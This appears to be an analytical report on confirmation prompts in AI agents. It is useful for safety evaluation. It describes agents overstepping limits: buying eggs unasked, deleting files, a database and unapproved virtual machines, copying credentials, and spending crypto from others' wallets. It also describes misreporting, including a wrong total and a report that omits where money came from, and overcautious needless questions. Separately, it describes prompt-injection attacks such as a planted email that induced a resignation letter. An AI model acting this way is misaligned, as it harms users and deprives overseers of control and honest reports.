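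In the Astra card, OpenAI describes work by three outside organisations, none of which repeats the confirmation test. Gray Swan, a security company, tested resistance to prompt injection. Apollo Research looked for strategic deception and sabotage. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Astra would attack systems outside the agreed limits of a simulated cybersecurity exercise.

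UK AISI's exercise comes closest to a test of confirmations. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of these cases, its written reasoning identified the messages as automated. The setting was far from ordinary shopping or email, and Astra often considered that the exercise might be a simulation, which may have affected its behavior. Still, the exercise showed that an agent can ask at the right moment and then act without an answer, a failure that confirmation recall can miss.

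## Confirmations as a defence against hostile web pages

Confirmations are mainly a check on the agent's own mistakes, but they are also a second line of defence against prompt injection. If an instruction planted in a web page leads the agent to a checkout, a user who never wanted the purchase can refuse it without knowing about the attack.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an internal demonstration in which a user asked the agent in Atlas to draft an out-of-office reply. A planted email in the inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, and the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The agent was supposed to ask before sending an email, but OpenAI's written account doesn't mention a request for approval. The agent may have failed to ask, or OpenAI may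 have switched confirmations off to show the attack.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses such attacks using two terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (something the agent can do that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a stranger). Most defences work at the source, by detecting the planted text or training the model to ignore it. A confirmation works at the sink, so it could stop even a new kind of attack, as long as the attack ends in a step that needs approval.

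Operator was supposed to ask the user before following instructions from emails or websites, so the check came when it encountered a planted instruction. The passage that Willison quoted from its system prompt also required it to ignore any instructions on screen. The two rules don't fit together well, because an agent that ignores a planted instruction has no reason to ask the user about it.

### How often the models obeyed planted instructions

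OpenAI tested Operator on 31 scenarios that had fooled older versions of the model at some point. It reported the model's susceptibility, so lower is better:

- No safeguards: 62%
- Written instructions only: 47%
- Final model, January 2025: 23%
- Operator o3, May 2025: 20%

Written instructions alone removed about a quarter of the failures. The final model, which OpenAI had also made more robust, removed nearly two thirds.

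With 31 scenarios, 23% is about seven failures, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 11% to 40%. The improvement to 20% in May is a difference of about one scenario, so it is weak evidence that the o3 version resisted attacks better. Neither 62% nor 47% matches a whole number of scenarios out of 31, which suggests OpenAI ran each scenario several times.

These figures don't measure how often hostile pages would succeed in real use. OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, which makes the test harder than ordinary browsing. But OpenAI had time to fix these weaknesses, so the model might do worse against a new attack. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one "truly concerning" case, which the separate monitor caught.

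For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI published the share of attacks that the model resisted, so higher scores are better here. All three tests used the visual browser.

| Test | Operator 4o | Operator o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 58% | 75% | 67% |

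ChatGPT agent was the best of the three at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but it failed a third of the tests in which the attacker wanted it to find private data, compared with a quarter for Operator o3. OpenAI did not report the number of cases, so the sampling error is unknown.

These tests measured the model's behavior without the monitors, confirmations and other defenses around it. The 33% failure rate therefore doesn't measure how often the finished product would have leaked data. A user would need the failure rate with all the defenses working together, which OpenAI didn't give.

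Willison was skeptical of OpenAI's defenses at launch. In February 2025, he reported that Rehberger had shown Operator could leak private data despite these safeguards.

### The monitor

Operator's monitor was a second model that checked the screen for prompt injections and paused the agent when it detected a possible one. In May 2025, OpenAI called the monitor the "primary layer of defense" and described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "base layers".

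OpenAI tested the monitor on 77 attempted attacks from red-teaming sessions and reported 99% recall and 90% precision. The monitor missed one borderline attempt, which did not work on Operator. It raised 46 false alarms on 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, or about one per 300 screens.

That is still enough to interrupt people fairly often. If false alarms were independent, a 30-step task with one screenshot per step would have about a 10% chance of at least one.

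The precision figure also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one screen in 10,000 contained an attack. Out of a million screens, the monitor would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and flag about 3,400 harmless screens, so its precision would be about 3%. A user who saw an alarm would usually be right to think that nothing was wrong, though this is no reason to remove the monitor.

The alarm also works as a request for approval, because the user has to decide whether Operator should resume. In a screenshot that Willison published, Operator had paused because the screen contained the words "I can assist with any user request", which the user had typed as the caption for a meme. Operator offered two buttons, "Keep paused" and "Mark safe and resume".

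OpenAI can update the monitor quickly. After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This suggests that the 99% applies to attacks OpenAI already knew about, so 79% may be a better estimate of its recall on new ones.

### How much depends on the user

The best outside evidence comes from *RedTeamCUA*, an Ohio State University study. Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, then planted an attacker's instructions in them. They gave agents ordinary tasks, such as installing software with the help of a forum post, and counted how often an agent achieved the attacker's goal in at least one of three runs.

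Operator was scored in two ways across 864 cases. The first counted an attack as blocked if the monitor raised an alarm or if Operator asked for approval while carrying out the attacker's task, which assumes that the user always refuses. In the second, Operator got permission every time, as it might from a user who isn't paying attention. Attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases under the first method and 30.9% under the second. Most users presumably fall somewhere between.

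Liao and colleagues also ran 50 of the riskiest cases from start to finish, so that the agent had to find its own way to the planted text. Attacks succeeded in 10% of these cases with the careful user and 42% with the careless one. With the careful user, the 50 cases ended as follows:

- The monitor stopped 30.
- A request for permission stopped 3.
- The agent ignored the text, never reached it or failed to finish the attacker's task in 12.
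- The attack succeeded in 5.

The monitor provided most of the protection, which is consistent with OpenAI's ranking. The figure of three probably understates how much protection confirmations could provide alone, because the monitor often stopped the agent before it reached a step that needed approval.

But the results are less reassuring for the eight cases that got past the monitor, where the outcome depended on whether the agent asked for approval. It asked in three of them (38%) and completed the attack in the other five. OpenAI reported a much higher rate, 92%, for Operator on its own test. The sample is tiny (the 95% interval is about 14% to 69%), and the researchers had picked these cases because the attacks worked so well. The tasks also involved changing files and settings on a computer, not shopping or sending emails. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that an agent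 asks as reliably under attack as it does during ordinary tasks.

### When a confirmation fails

A confirmation stops an attack only if the agent treats the step as consequential, still follows its rules about asking for approval, and tells the user enough to realise that they didn't request the action.

Data theft often fails to meet the first condition, because a step such as opening a link looks harmless. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry private information to the site's owner, and that the agent may load it in the background without the user noticing. Some attacks only make the agent give bad advice, so there is no risky step for the user to approve. In one example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an instruction planted in an apartment listing causes the agent to recommend that apartment.

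The second condition is hard to meet because the model that decides whether to ask is the one the attacker has misled. OpenAI gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as routine office correspondence and claimed the user's assistant had "full authorization" to do what the attacker wanted. The attack worked 50% of the time in a test with one user request. An agent that believes such a claim may see no reason to ask. OpenAI's system cards for Operator and ChatGPT agent don't report how often a misled agent still asks for approval.

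An example from the Operator card shows why the third condition matters. A user asks Operator to open Gmail and check their email. Operator finds a message with a link to a survey and asks whether to open the link and take the survey. OpenAI presents this as an attack that its safeguards stopped, and Operator did pause at a good moment. But it described the survey as one "that you requested me to complete", although the user had only asked it to check their email.

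Operator had accepted the email's claim about who wanted the survey and repeated it to the user. A user with a good memory would be suspicious, but someone who had signed up for several surveys that week might say yes. A better question would have been: "An email asks me to open a link and take a survey. This wasn't part of your request. Should I ignore it?"

Vague instructions make the problem worse. OpenAI advises against telling an agent to "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because this makes it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. Such instructions also make it harder for the user to spot a suspicious approval request, since almost any action would seem to fit. Someone who had asked only for an out-of-office reply would be much more likely to notice an approval request about a resignation letter.

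### Checks outside the model

OpenAI has since added a warning that doesn't rely on the model to request approval. OpenAI says that before an agent automatically loads a web address, separate software checks whether that exact address is in an index of public pages. A crawler builds the index without access to users' conversations, so an address found there is unlikely to contain a user's private data. If the address isn't in the index, the software either directs the agent to try another site or warns the user before opening it.

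The version OpenAI described in March 2026 can show the user the information that would be sent and ask them to confirm. This improves on the survey question because the check can work even when the attacker has completely fooled the model, and because the user sees the data instead of the model's account of it.

This safeguard protects against leaks through web addresses but doesn't make the page itself trustworthy. It also relies on the user to read the warning. OpenAI rejected a simple list of trusted sites partly because too many false alarms can "train people to click through prompts without thinking".

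### Can OpenAI solve the problem?

OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely. In November 2025, it called prompt injection a "frontier, challenging research problem", but said it had not yet seen attackers use it on a significant scale. In December, it wrote that the problem, much like scams aimed at people, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that firm guarantees were difficult. By March 2026, it was recommending that developers design their systems to limit the damage from attacks that succeed.

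Confirmations fit that approach, but they also pass some of the responsibility to the user. The technology site The Decoder objected to OpenAI's comparison with scams for this reason, arguing that people can learn to recognise a scam, whereas OpenAI is responsible for fixing a technical flaw in its agent. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that experts considered the risks "a feature not a bug". If they are right, a final check will still be needed however good the training becomes. The Decoder's objection is strongest where the user can't see what is wrong, as with the survey, and weaker where the screen shows an unwanted purchase.

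The models themselves have become much harder to fool. OpenAI built an automated attacker that proposes a planted instruction, uses a simulation to test how the agent would respond, and tries again. OpenAI then trains its agents against the attacks that work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that attacks hidden in emails, web pages and similar material succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported 99.79% resistance, meaning that 0.21% of attacks succeeded.

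TechRepublic cautioned that those rates come from OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a real breach. If the rates held in real use, an instruction planted on a page that 1,000 agents read would fool about 38 of them if they ran on Sol, or about two if they ran on Astra.

Attackers can also try more than once. OpenAI reported that, on a set of 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. OpenAI's undated *Understanding prompt injections* still advises users to check the details before they approve an action, and warns that even this may not prevent every attack.

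## Actions taken without approval in real use

OpenAI's system cards cover tasks that OpenAI chose. Evidence from real use comes mostly from people who lost money or files and then wrote about it. In the best-documented case with a browser agent, the agent bought a dozen eggs without the user's approval.

### The egg order

In early 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler gave Operator his address and asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered". He described this in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), which the NZ Herald republished.

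Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. Fowler supplied them without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price, but Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase:

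- Eggs: $13.19
- Delivery: $7.99
- Service fees: $4.00
- Tip: $3.00
- Priority fee: $3.00
- Bag fee: $0.25
- **Total: $31.43**

Operator reasonably left Mercato, because meeting its order minimum would have taken four dozen eggs. But Fowler had asked only for a price. Operator also reported the total as $19.68, which was $11.75 too low. Fowler thought Instacart's checkout screen had probably obscured some of the fees.

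OpenAI told him that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and it promised stricter requirements for transactions and better detection of ambiguous situations. The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. It had reason to expect them, because in its own test Operator had asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that required it.

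The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1028*, dated 7 February 2025. The entry's only source is Fowler's column, so it doesn't independently confirm his account. OpenAI's admission is much better corroboration.

### Which safeguards should have applied

| Safeguard | Did it cover this order? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Yes, because it was a purchase | Operator didn't ask |
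| Takeover for payment | Only if someone had to enter card details | The card was already on file |
| Watch mode | Probably not | Operator carried on after Fowler left |
| Proactive refusal | No, because OpenAI allowed grocery orders | Operator accepted the task |

Nothing suggests that Instacart was among the sites with watch mode, and if it was, watch mode failed too. Once the cart was full, the confirmation was therefore probably the only safeguard left before payment.

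OpenAI's statement did not explain why Operator skipped it. There are at least three possible causes:

- **Operator misunderstood the request.** A request for eggs "I can have delivered", followed by an address, looks a little like an order. OpenAI's promise about ambiguous situations fits this explanation. But it only explains why Operator tried to buy the eggs, since the rule required a question before any purchase, even one the user had requested.
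- **Operator misread the page.** Fowler had mentioned checking the final price, and many shops show it only at the checkout. Operator may have clicked a button that it expected to reveal the total. It misread another page in his tests, and OpenAI told him it was working on the model's "perception".
- **Operator recognised the purchase and still didn't ask.** Training made the question likely, not certain.

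The last screenshots before the click, together with the model's reasoning, might show which of these is right. Without them, all three are guesses.

### Three different failures

With the eggs, Operator failed to ask the user and also acted outside its task. Either failure can occur without the other. An agent told to buy eggs stays within its task even if it buys them without asking. If an agent told only to compare prices asks "Shall I buy these?", it has strayed from its task, but the user can easily stop it.

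An agent can also misdescribe an action when it asks for approval. This nearly happened when Fowler had Operator look for a cheaper internet plan. Operator reported one for $13 a month, but the page showed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was paying. If Operator had asked for approval to switch to "the $13 plan", he might have agreed to one that cost about $55. He discovered the error by looking at the browser. When he asked Operator for the total, it gave the right one and added that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period, which would have made the new plan more expensive than the old one.

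A permission prompt can mislead even a user who reads it, as a case with another company's agent shows. In September 2026, Meta's Muse accepted a $600 offer for a keyboard that the reviewer Matt Robb was selling and gave the buyer his pickup address. According to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, Robb had chosen "Always" when Muse asked for permission, but thought it would still ask him about offers. Meta denied any breach of its privacy controls and said it would make the permission prompt clearer.

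The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A payment check outside the model can stop a purchase that the agent never asked about. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) describes one example, the face or fingerprint check in ChatGPT Wallet. That check might not have protected Fowler, though, because an agent signed in to a shop that already has the user's card may not need the Wallet.

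Dellinger reports in *ChatGPT Is Ready to Reach Into Your Wallet* that OpenAI also plans to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, categories or time. If a user allowed $50 a week for groceries, the agent could then buy the same $31 eggs without breaking any rule. The limit would cap the loss, but the agent could still buy eggs for a user who only wanted to know the price.

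### Later cases, mostly outside the browser

Fowler's purchase has no equally well-documented counterpart with ChatGPT agent or the cloud browser. The clearest later cases involve GPT-5.6 Sol working as a coding agent, which runs commands on a computer instead of clicking through websites. Three users reported destructive mistakes in July 2026:

- **Matt Shumer**, an investor, lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent got the location of the folder wrong and ran a command that deleted everything in it until he stopped the process.
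- **Bruno Lemos**, a software engineer, asked for sample data for local testing. The agent ran a set of tests whose cleanup step emptied tables in his live database. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* notes that the address for the test database pointed to the live one.
- **Joey Kudish**, a developer, said the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had never requested. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that he recovered his files from backups.

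Kudish's case is the clearest example of an agent acting outside its task. Lemos's case is different because the agent may have misidentified the database it was clearing as a test database, much as a browser agent can confuse "Buy now" with "Add to cart".

OpenAI investigated "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said this happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without automatic review or a sandbox, which limits what a program can change (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model then tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and deleted the real one by mistake. OpenAI called such cases extremely rare but accepted that they shouldn't happen even without those protections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. It promised further safeguards.

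Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that on 26 June 2026, during training at OpenAI, an internal research model spent cryptocurrency from someone else's account. The model was updating a trading app and needed tokens to try it out on Sepolia, a test network where tokens have little real value.

Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model could not get free tokens, so it wrote a script that generated accounts from publicly known recovery phrases. It picked an account with enough tokens from the 362 resulting addresses. It briefly considered whether spending the tokens was ethical, decided that they were "effectively abandoned", and paid with them. Its final report did not mention where the money had come from.

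This model was not serving a customer and had no user to ask. But its reasoning is relevant to confirmations because it recognised that permission was in question and decided for itself. OpenAI concluded that a model can replace the account holder's permission with "its own judgment about likely harm". An agent that reasons this way could skip a confirmation whenever it expects the user not to mind.

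### GPT-5.6 and actions beyond the user's intent

OpenAI had already reported a related pattern when it released GPT-5.6. In agentic coding, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although OpenAI described the absolute rates as low.

OpenAI compared the models by giving each one the opening parts of internal coding sessions and having it continue from the same point. A third model simulated the tools' responses so that the replay could not change real files. A monitor then graded the final turn for misaligned behavior on a scale from 0 to 4.

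Sol took more actions at level 3, which covers behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking for approval and uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. Level 4 requires a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI saw no such case with Sol.

In one session, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped their processes and removed working files. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work on one of them. In another session, a job could not read its files, so Sol searched the computer for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine to get the job running again.

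OpenAI attributes this behavior to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its assumption that instructions allow anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. OpenAI suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings explains part of the increase. Instructions that emphasize persistence can strengthen the effect.

The comparison is useful because both models started from the same sessions, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. But the replays were not perfectly realistic. When OpenAI asked Sol to pick the real session out of a pair, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI also warns that its staff use the model differently from its customers, so the results don't directly measure the risk to the public.

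#### Why a browser test might miss this

Sol requested approval before 98% of payments in OpenAI's confirmation test. This doesn't contradict the coding results, because the test could miss actions taken without approval.

Whoever writes a confirmation test has to know in advance which action requires approval. If the task is to buy shoes, the grader can check that the agent asked before the purchase, but may miss that it then deleted the shop's old emails, because nobody expected that. Fowler's request might not have qualified for such a test, since finding a price requires no confirmation. However, OpenAI's unpublished test tasks may include some like it.

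Permission can also cover the type of action but not its target. The user with the virtual machines had approved deletions, so a grader who checked only the type of action might have accepted the deletion of machines 5, 6 and 7. To catch the mistake, the grader would have to compare the names of the deleted machines with those the user had approved.

Obstacles can also lead an agent to act without approval. Sol searched for credentials after a job failed, and the research model searched for wallets after it couldn't get free tokens. A test in which every shop loads and every payment works gives the agent nothing to work around. Long coding sessions present many more obstacles than a short errand in a browser, and a single command can delete thousands of files without anything resembling a checkout page.

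Finally, the behavior may be too rare for a small test. If it occurred in one of every 5,000 tasks, a 607-task test would miss it about 89% of the time (0.9998 to the power of 607). A company with millions of users would still see it regularly.

### Outside trials

Fowler's column also covers about a week of using Operator, which booked a restaurant, made a meme and changed a Facebook privacy setting for him. It got a date wrong on a calendar and failed at web research and at negotiating with a customer service agent. Fowler doesn't say whether Operator asked before making the booking or changing the setting, so we can't work out how often it acted without approval, even for this one user.

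The study of hostile pages by Liao and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent benchmark. Attacks on Operator succeeded in about 66 of the 864 cases even when the user refused every request. In those cases, Operator did not ask for a confirmation or raise an alarm that could have stopped the attack.

In those 66 cases, outside researchers got an agent to act without approval under controlled conditions. The cases do not give a rate of missed confirmations, because the researchers counted successful attacks rather than steps that required approval, and each case had three runs in which an attack could succeed. A benchmark for ordinary use would need harmless tasks, some with a consequential step and some without, and a record of every action the agent took.

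### From cases to a rate

Fowler's column and OpenAI's reply together establish that Operator could buy something without asking, but a single case can't show how often this happened.

Public reports are a poor sample of actions taken without approval. Users who wanted the purchase anyway are unlikely to complain, and those who never check their card statements wouldn't know about it. Fowler could publicize his case in his newspaper column. Journalists also retell the same story, as AARP did with the egg purchase, which can make one failure look like several.

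Collections of cases have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the research organisation METR, lists 44 incidents but includes only agents that deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so it would leave out an agent that clicked a button by mistake. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, found nearly 700 incidents in more than 18,000 transcripts that people had shared on X, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. That is almost 4% of the transcripts, but people are far more likely to share a conversation in which something strange happened.

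A lack of cases is just as hard to interpret, because few people seem to shop this way. Dellinger reports that agents, not only OpenAI's, placed just 500 Uber Eats orders in the last week of October 2026. If the agents had failed to ask for approval before one order in 50, there would have been about ten unapproved orders that week, most of them probably for food the customer wanted.

To give a real rate, OpenAI would have to publish, for each product and model:

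- the number of purchases, sent messages, deletions and other actions that required approval;
- how many of them the agent carried out without asking, leaving out those the user had validly approved in advance;
- how many of the unapproved actions the user had not wanted;
- how OpenAI found these cases, and how often its method was wrong.

The number of requests alone would not be enough to measure how often the agent skips approval, because many requests involve no risky action. OpenAI had that number, since it counted every ChatGPT agent request against a monthly limit. Suppose 50,000 requests led to 1,000 purchases, and the agent made 10 of those without approval. The failure rate would be 0.02% per request but 1% per purchase, and the second figure is what matters to someone about to buy something.

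OpenAI already has some of the tools for such a count. Its *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether agents interpret instructions properly when they handle sensitive data or make destructive changes. The system can miss problems and flag legitimate actions, so people would also have to review a random sample. If they checked 10,000 purchases and found 20 without the required approval, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.13% to 0.31%.

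Reviewing old logs can be slow and expensive. OpenAI discovered the wallet case on 25 September, three months after it happened. Its review of other unauthorized activity by its agents reportedly cost more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*. A random sample of purchases would be a much smaller job. OpenAI used to publish test results instead, in publications such as system cards, because it treated misalignment "largely as a research question", according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it had begun to see new kinds of real-world impact in 2026.

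## Unnecessary questions and approvals given without checking

Operator asked too little when it bought Fowler's eggs, but several early reviewers complained that it needed too much supervision. Futurism argued at the launch that having to confirm important tasks "throws a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts for its user. Keegan expected people to spend more time babysitting Operator than the task itself would take. TweakTown's *AI Agents like OpenAI's 'Operator' have a long way to go* quoted a reviewer who said it asked "so many follow-up questions that it negated any time saved".

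### What a question costs

Confirmations accounted for only part of the time these reviewers lost. On launch day, the reviewer in Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent* needed 15 minutes to get six bananas, a pack of seltzer and some raspberries into an Instacart cart. This was because Operator started looking for milk in Des Moines, Iowa, and then tried to enter the shop's address as the delivery address, not because it asked for approval too often. Asking at the start where the reviewer lived (San Francisco) would have saved time.

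Confirmations take up the user's attention, which is a stronger argument against them than the delay to the agent. To check a request properly, the user has to look at the page, compare it with what they asked for, and then return to what they were doing. A user who skips these steps saves time but gets little protection. A faster agent doesn't remove this tradeoff, because the user still needs time to check.

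Suppose a restaurant booking takes five minutes by hand, and an agent interrupts the user three times. If each interruption takes up 30 seconds of checking and a minute of lost concentration, the user spends four and a half minutes to save five. With the same three interruptions, the agent would still save more than 55 minutes on a task that takes an hour by hand. The objection therefore applies mostly to short errands, which are what OpenAI advertised Operator for.

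OpenAI had reason to accept some unnecessary questions after the serious errors in its early trial. In the launch post, it presented questions "at critical points" as a way to keep the user in control. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thought this was a reasonable tradeoff. People would save less time, but where mistakes matter, they should avoid them at least as well as if they had done the task themselves. He also noted that Operator often asked for verification or clarification, sometimes more than once.

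### The same recall with two questions or 32

The table compares three agents on a hypothetical 32-step task in which the user spends ten seconds on each question. Two of the steps, sending an email and placing an order, are consequential, and the other 30 are harmless.

| When the agent asks | Questions | Recall | Precision | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 32 | 100% | 6% | 5 min 20 s |
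| At the two consequential steps and six harmless ones | 8 | 100% | 25% | 1 min 20 s |
| At the two consequential steps only | 2 | 100% | 100% | 20 s |

All three agents would get a perfect score on OpenAI's confirmation test. Real tasks can also be much longer. Keegan counted 146 steps when Operator looked up the refund on a canceled order in an OpenAI demonstration. An agent that asked at every step of that task would take up 24 minutes of the user's time.

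Whether a question is worth asking depends on what it can prevent. If one order in 20 is wrong and a wrong order takes half an hour to sort out, a user who spends ten seconds checking each order and always notices the mistake would avoid an average of 90 seconds of fixing per question. If a harmless step goes wrong equally often but takes ten seconds to fix, the question saves an average of half a second.

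This calculation treats every question separately. But someone who has just answered "yes" to 20 harmless questions may not read the twenty-first, even if it is the one about the order. Needless questions may therefore make the necessary ones less useful.

### Needless questions as a form of deception

OpenAI measures needless questions in ChatGPT conversations generally, not in Operator or ChatGPT agent specifically. The GPT-5.4 system card includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among its tests for deceptive behavior because OpenAI's earlier research had found unnecessary requests for confirmation in GPT-5.1 Thinking. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), tracks what appears to be the same behavior under the name "Confirmation Hacking", which it defines as seeking "needless confirmation or clarification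 instead of completing the task".

A needless question can mislead, though it isn't a lie in the ordinary sense. A model that asks "Would you like me to go ahead?" implies that it needs an answer when it could just do the work. The word "hacking" probably alludes to reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its developer wanted.

Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, label a sample of responses from real ChatGPT conversations. It found Confirmation Hacking at these rates:

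- GPT-5.2: 45.0 per 100,000 responses, or about one in 2,200
- GPT-5.4: 17.6 per 100,000 responses, or about one in 5,700

The paper shows the rate for GPT-5.1 only in a chart. The two rates correspond to about 90 cases in roughly 200,000 conversations and about 120 in roughly 700,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop.

The team had also forecast the rate for GPT-5.4 by having it continue real conversations with GPT-5.2, much as OpenAI replayed coding sessions to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The forecast of 22.6 per 100,000 was somewhat too high, but much closer than assuming no change. The researchers finalized it after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the real rate. Before launching a browser agent, a developer could use the same method to estimate how often it would ask needless questions. But the paper's largest errors came from conversations that the researchers couldn't reproduce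 faithfully, and live websites are hard to reproduce.

These rates don't measure how often an agent asks needlessly before it clicks. The sample excluded traffic from Codex, the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, and much of the remaining traffic presumably involved no actions. For example, a user might ask for a translation of a letter, and the model might ask whether to translate the whole letter, which wastes a turn even though nothing was at risk.

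Readers also can't calculate precision, the share of questions that were needed, from these rates without knowing the total number of questions. With 17.6 needless questions per 100,000 responses, precision would be 82% if GPT-5.4 asked for confirmation or clarification in 100 of those responses, but 12% if it asked in only 20.

A model can also lower its rate of unnecessary questions by asking fewer questions of every kind. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2, and that this was a weakness when information might be missing. But the two models had the same score for general confirmations in the browser test, so GPT-5.4 was no less likely to ask there when it should have.

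### How often people say yes

OpenAI has published no figures on how often users approve an agent's requests. The best data come from Anthropic, a rival developer, whose coding agent Claude Code used to ask by default before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reported an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%.

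A high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because, as Anthropic acknowledges, most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. If one command in 100 were dangerous, perfectly careful users would approve 99% of prompts, and users who never read them would approve 100%. To tell the two groups apart, researchers need to know which prompts users should have refused.

In an Anthropic test reported by the website Hyrax, testers reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands and stopped 143 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate stayed flat over the session, so the later commands were probably not harder to recognise. Anthropic was arguing for automatic review, so it had an interest in the comparison, but the decline within a session is what one would expect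 if people stop reading the prompts.

Smaller studies describe the same habit. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents before an experiment. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with the user's review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can't show how often approval without checking causes no problems.

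Developers should also be careful about using past approvals to decide when an agent can stop asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. If an agent stopped asking about an action because its user had approved it 20 times, the user might not have read any of those prompts.

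#### Do these figures apply to a browser agent?

The 13.6% is probably not a good estimate of how many mistakes Operator's users would catch. Claude Code could ask for approval dozens of times in a session, whereas an ordinary grocery order in Operator might involve one approval. "Place this order for $31.43?" is also easier to judge than a line of code. But programmers know what a dangerous command looks like, and an ordinary shopper may have no such training.

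The decline over a session is more likely to apply here, at least in repetitive work, because someone who approves 50 emails to clients one after another is in much the same position as a programmer approving 50 commands.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people more like ChatGPT's general users. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, errands and a trip to the airport. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for.

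One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the extra ones, so they did distinguish between the two. Their answers also varied with the action:

- Calling the airport to confirm the flight: 88% approved
- Permanently deleting an old work timesheet: 35%
- Reading recent bank transactions: 35%
- Buying a $25 lounge pass: 32%
- Posting publicly that the user was traveling: 21%

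Excluding the harmless phone call, participants approved 32% of the extra actions. Some may have liked the lounge pass, especially since the money wasn't real, so not every approval was necessarily an oversight. It is harder to explain why a third of participants let the assistant permanently delete a work file. The group spent an average of about eight seconds on each action.

### Fewer prompts

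Yan tested two ways of asking people less often, so that they would have more attention for each question. Neither made people more careful.

A second group of 44 was asked about only the ten actions that a model had flagged for review, including all seven extra ones. If only the extra actions were worth asking about, 70% of this group's questions were necessary (7 of 10), compared with 39% (7 of 18) for the first group, which was asked about every action. Yet the second group approved 46% of the extra actions, slightly more than the first.

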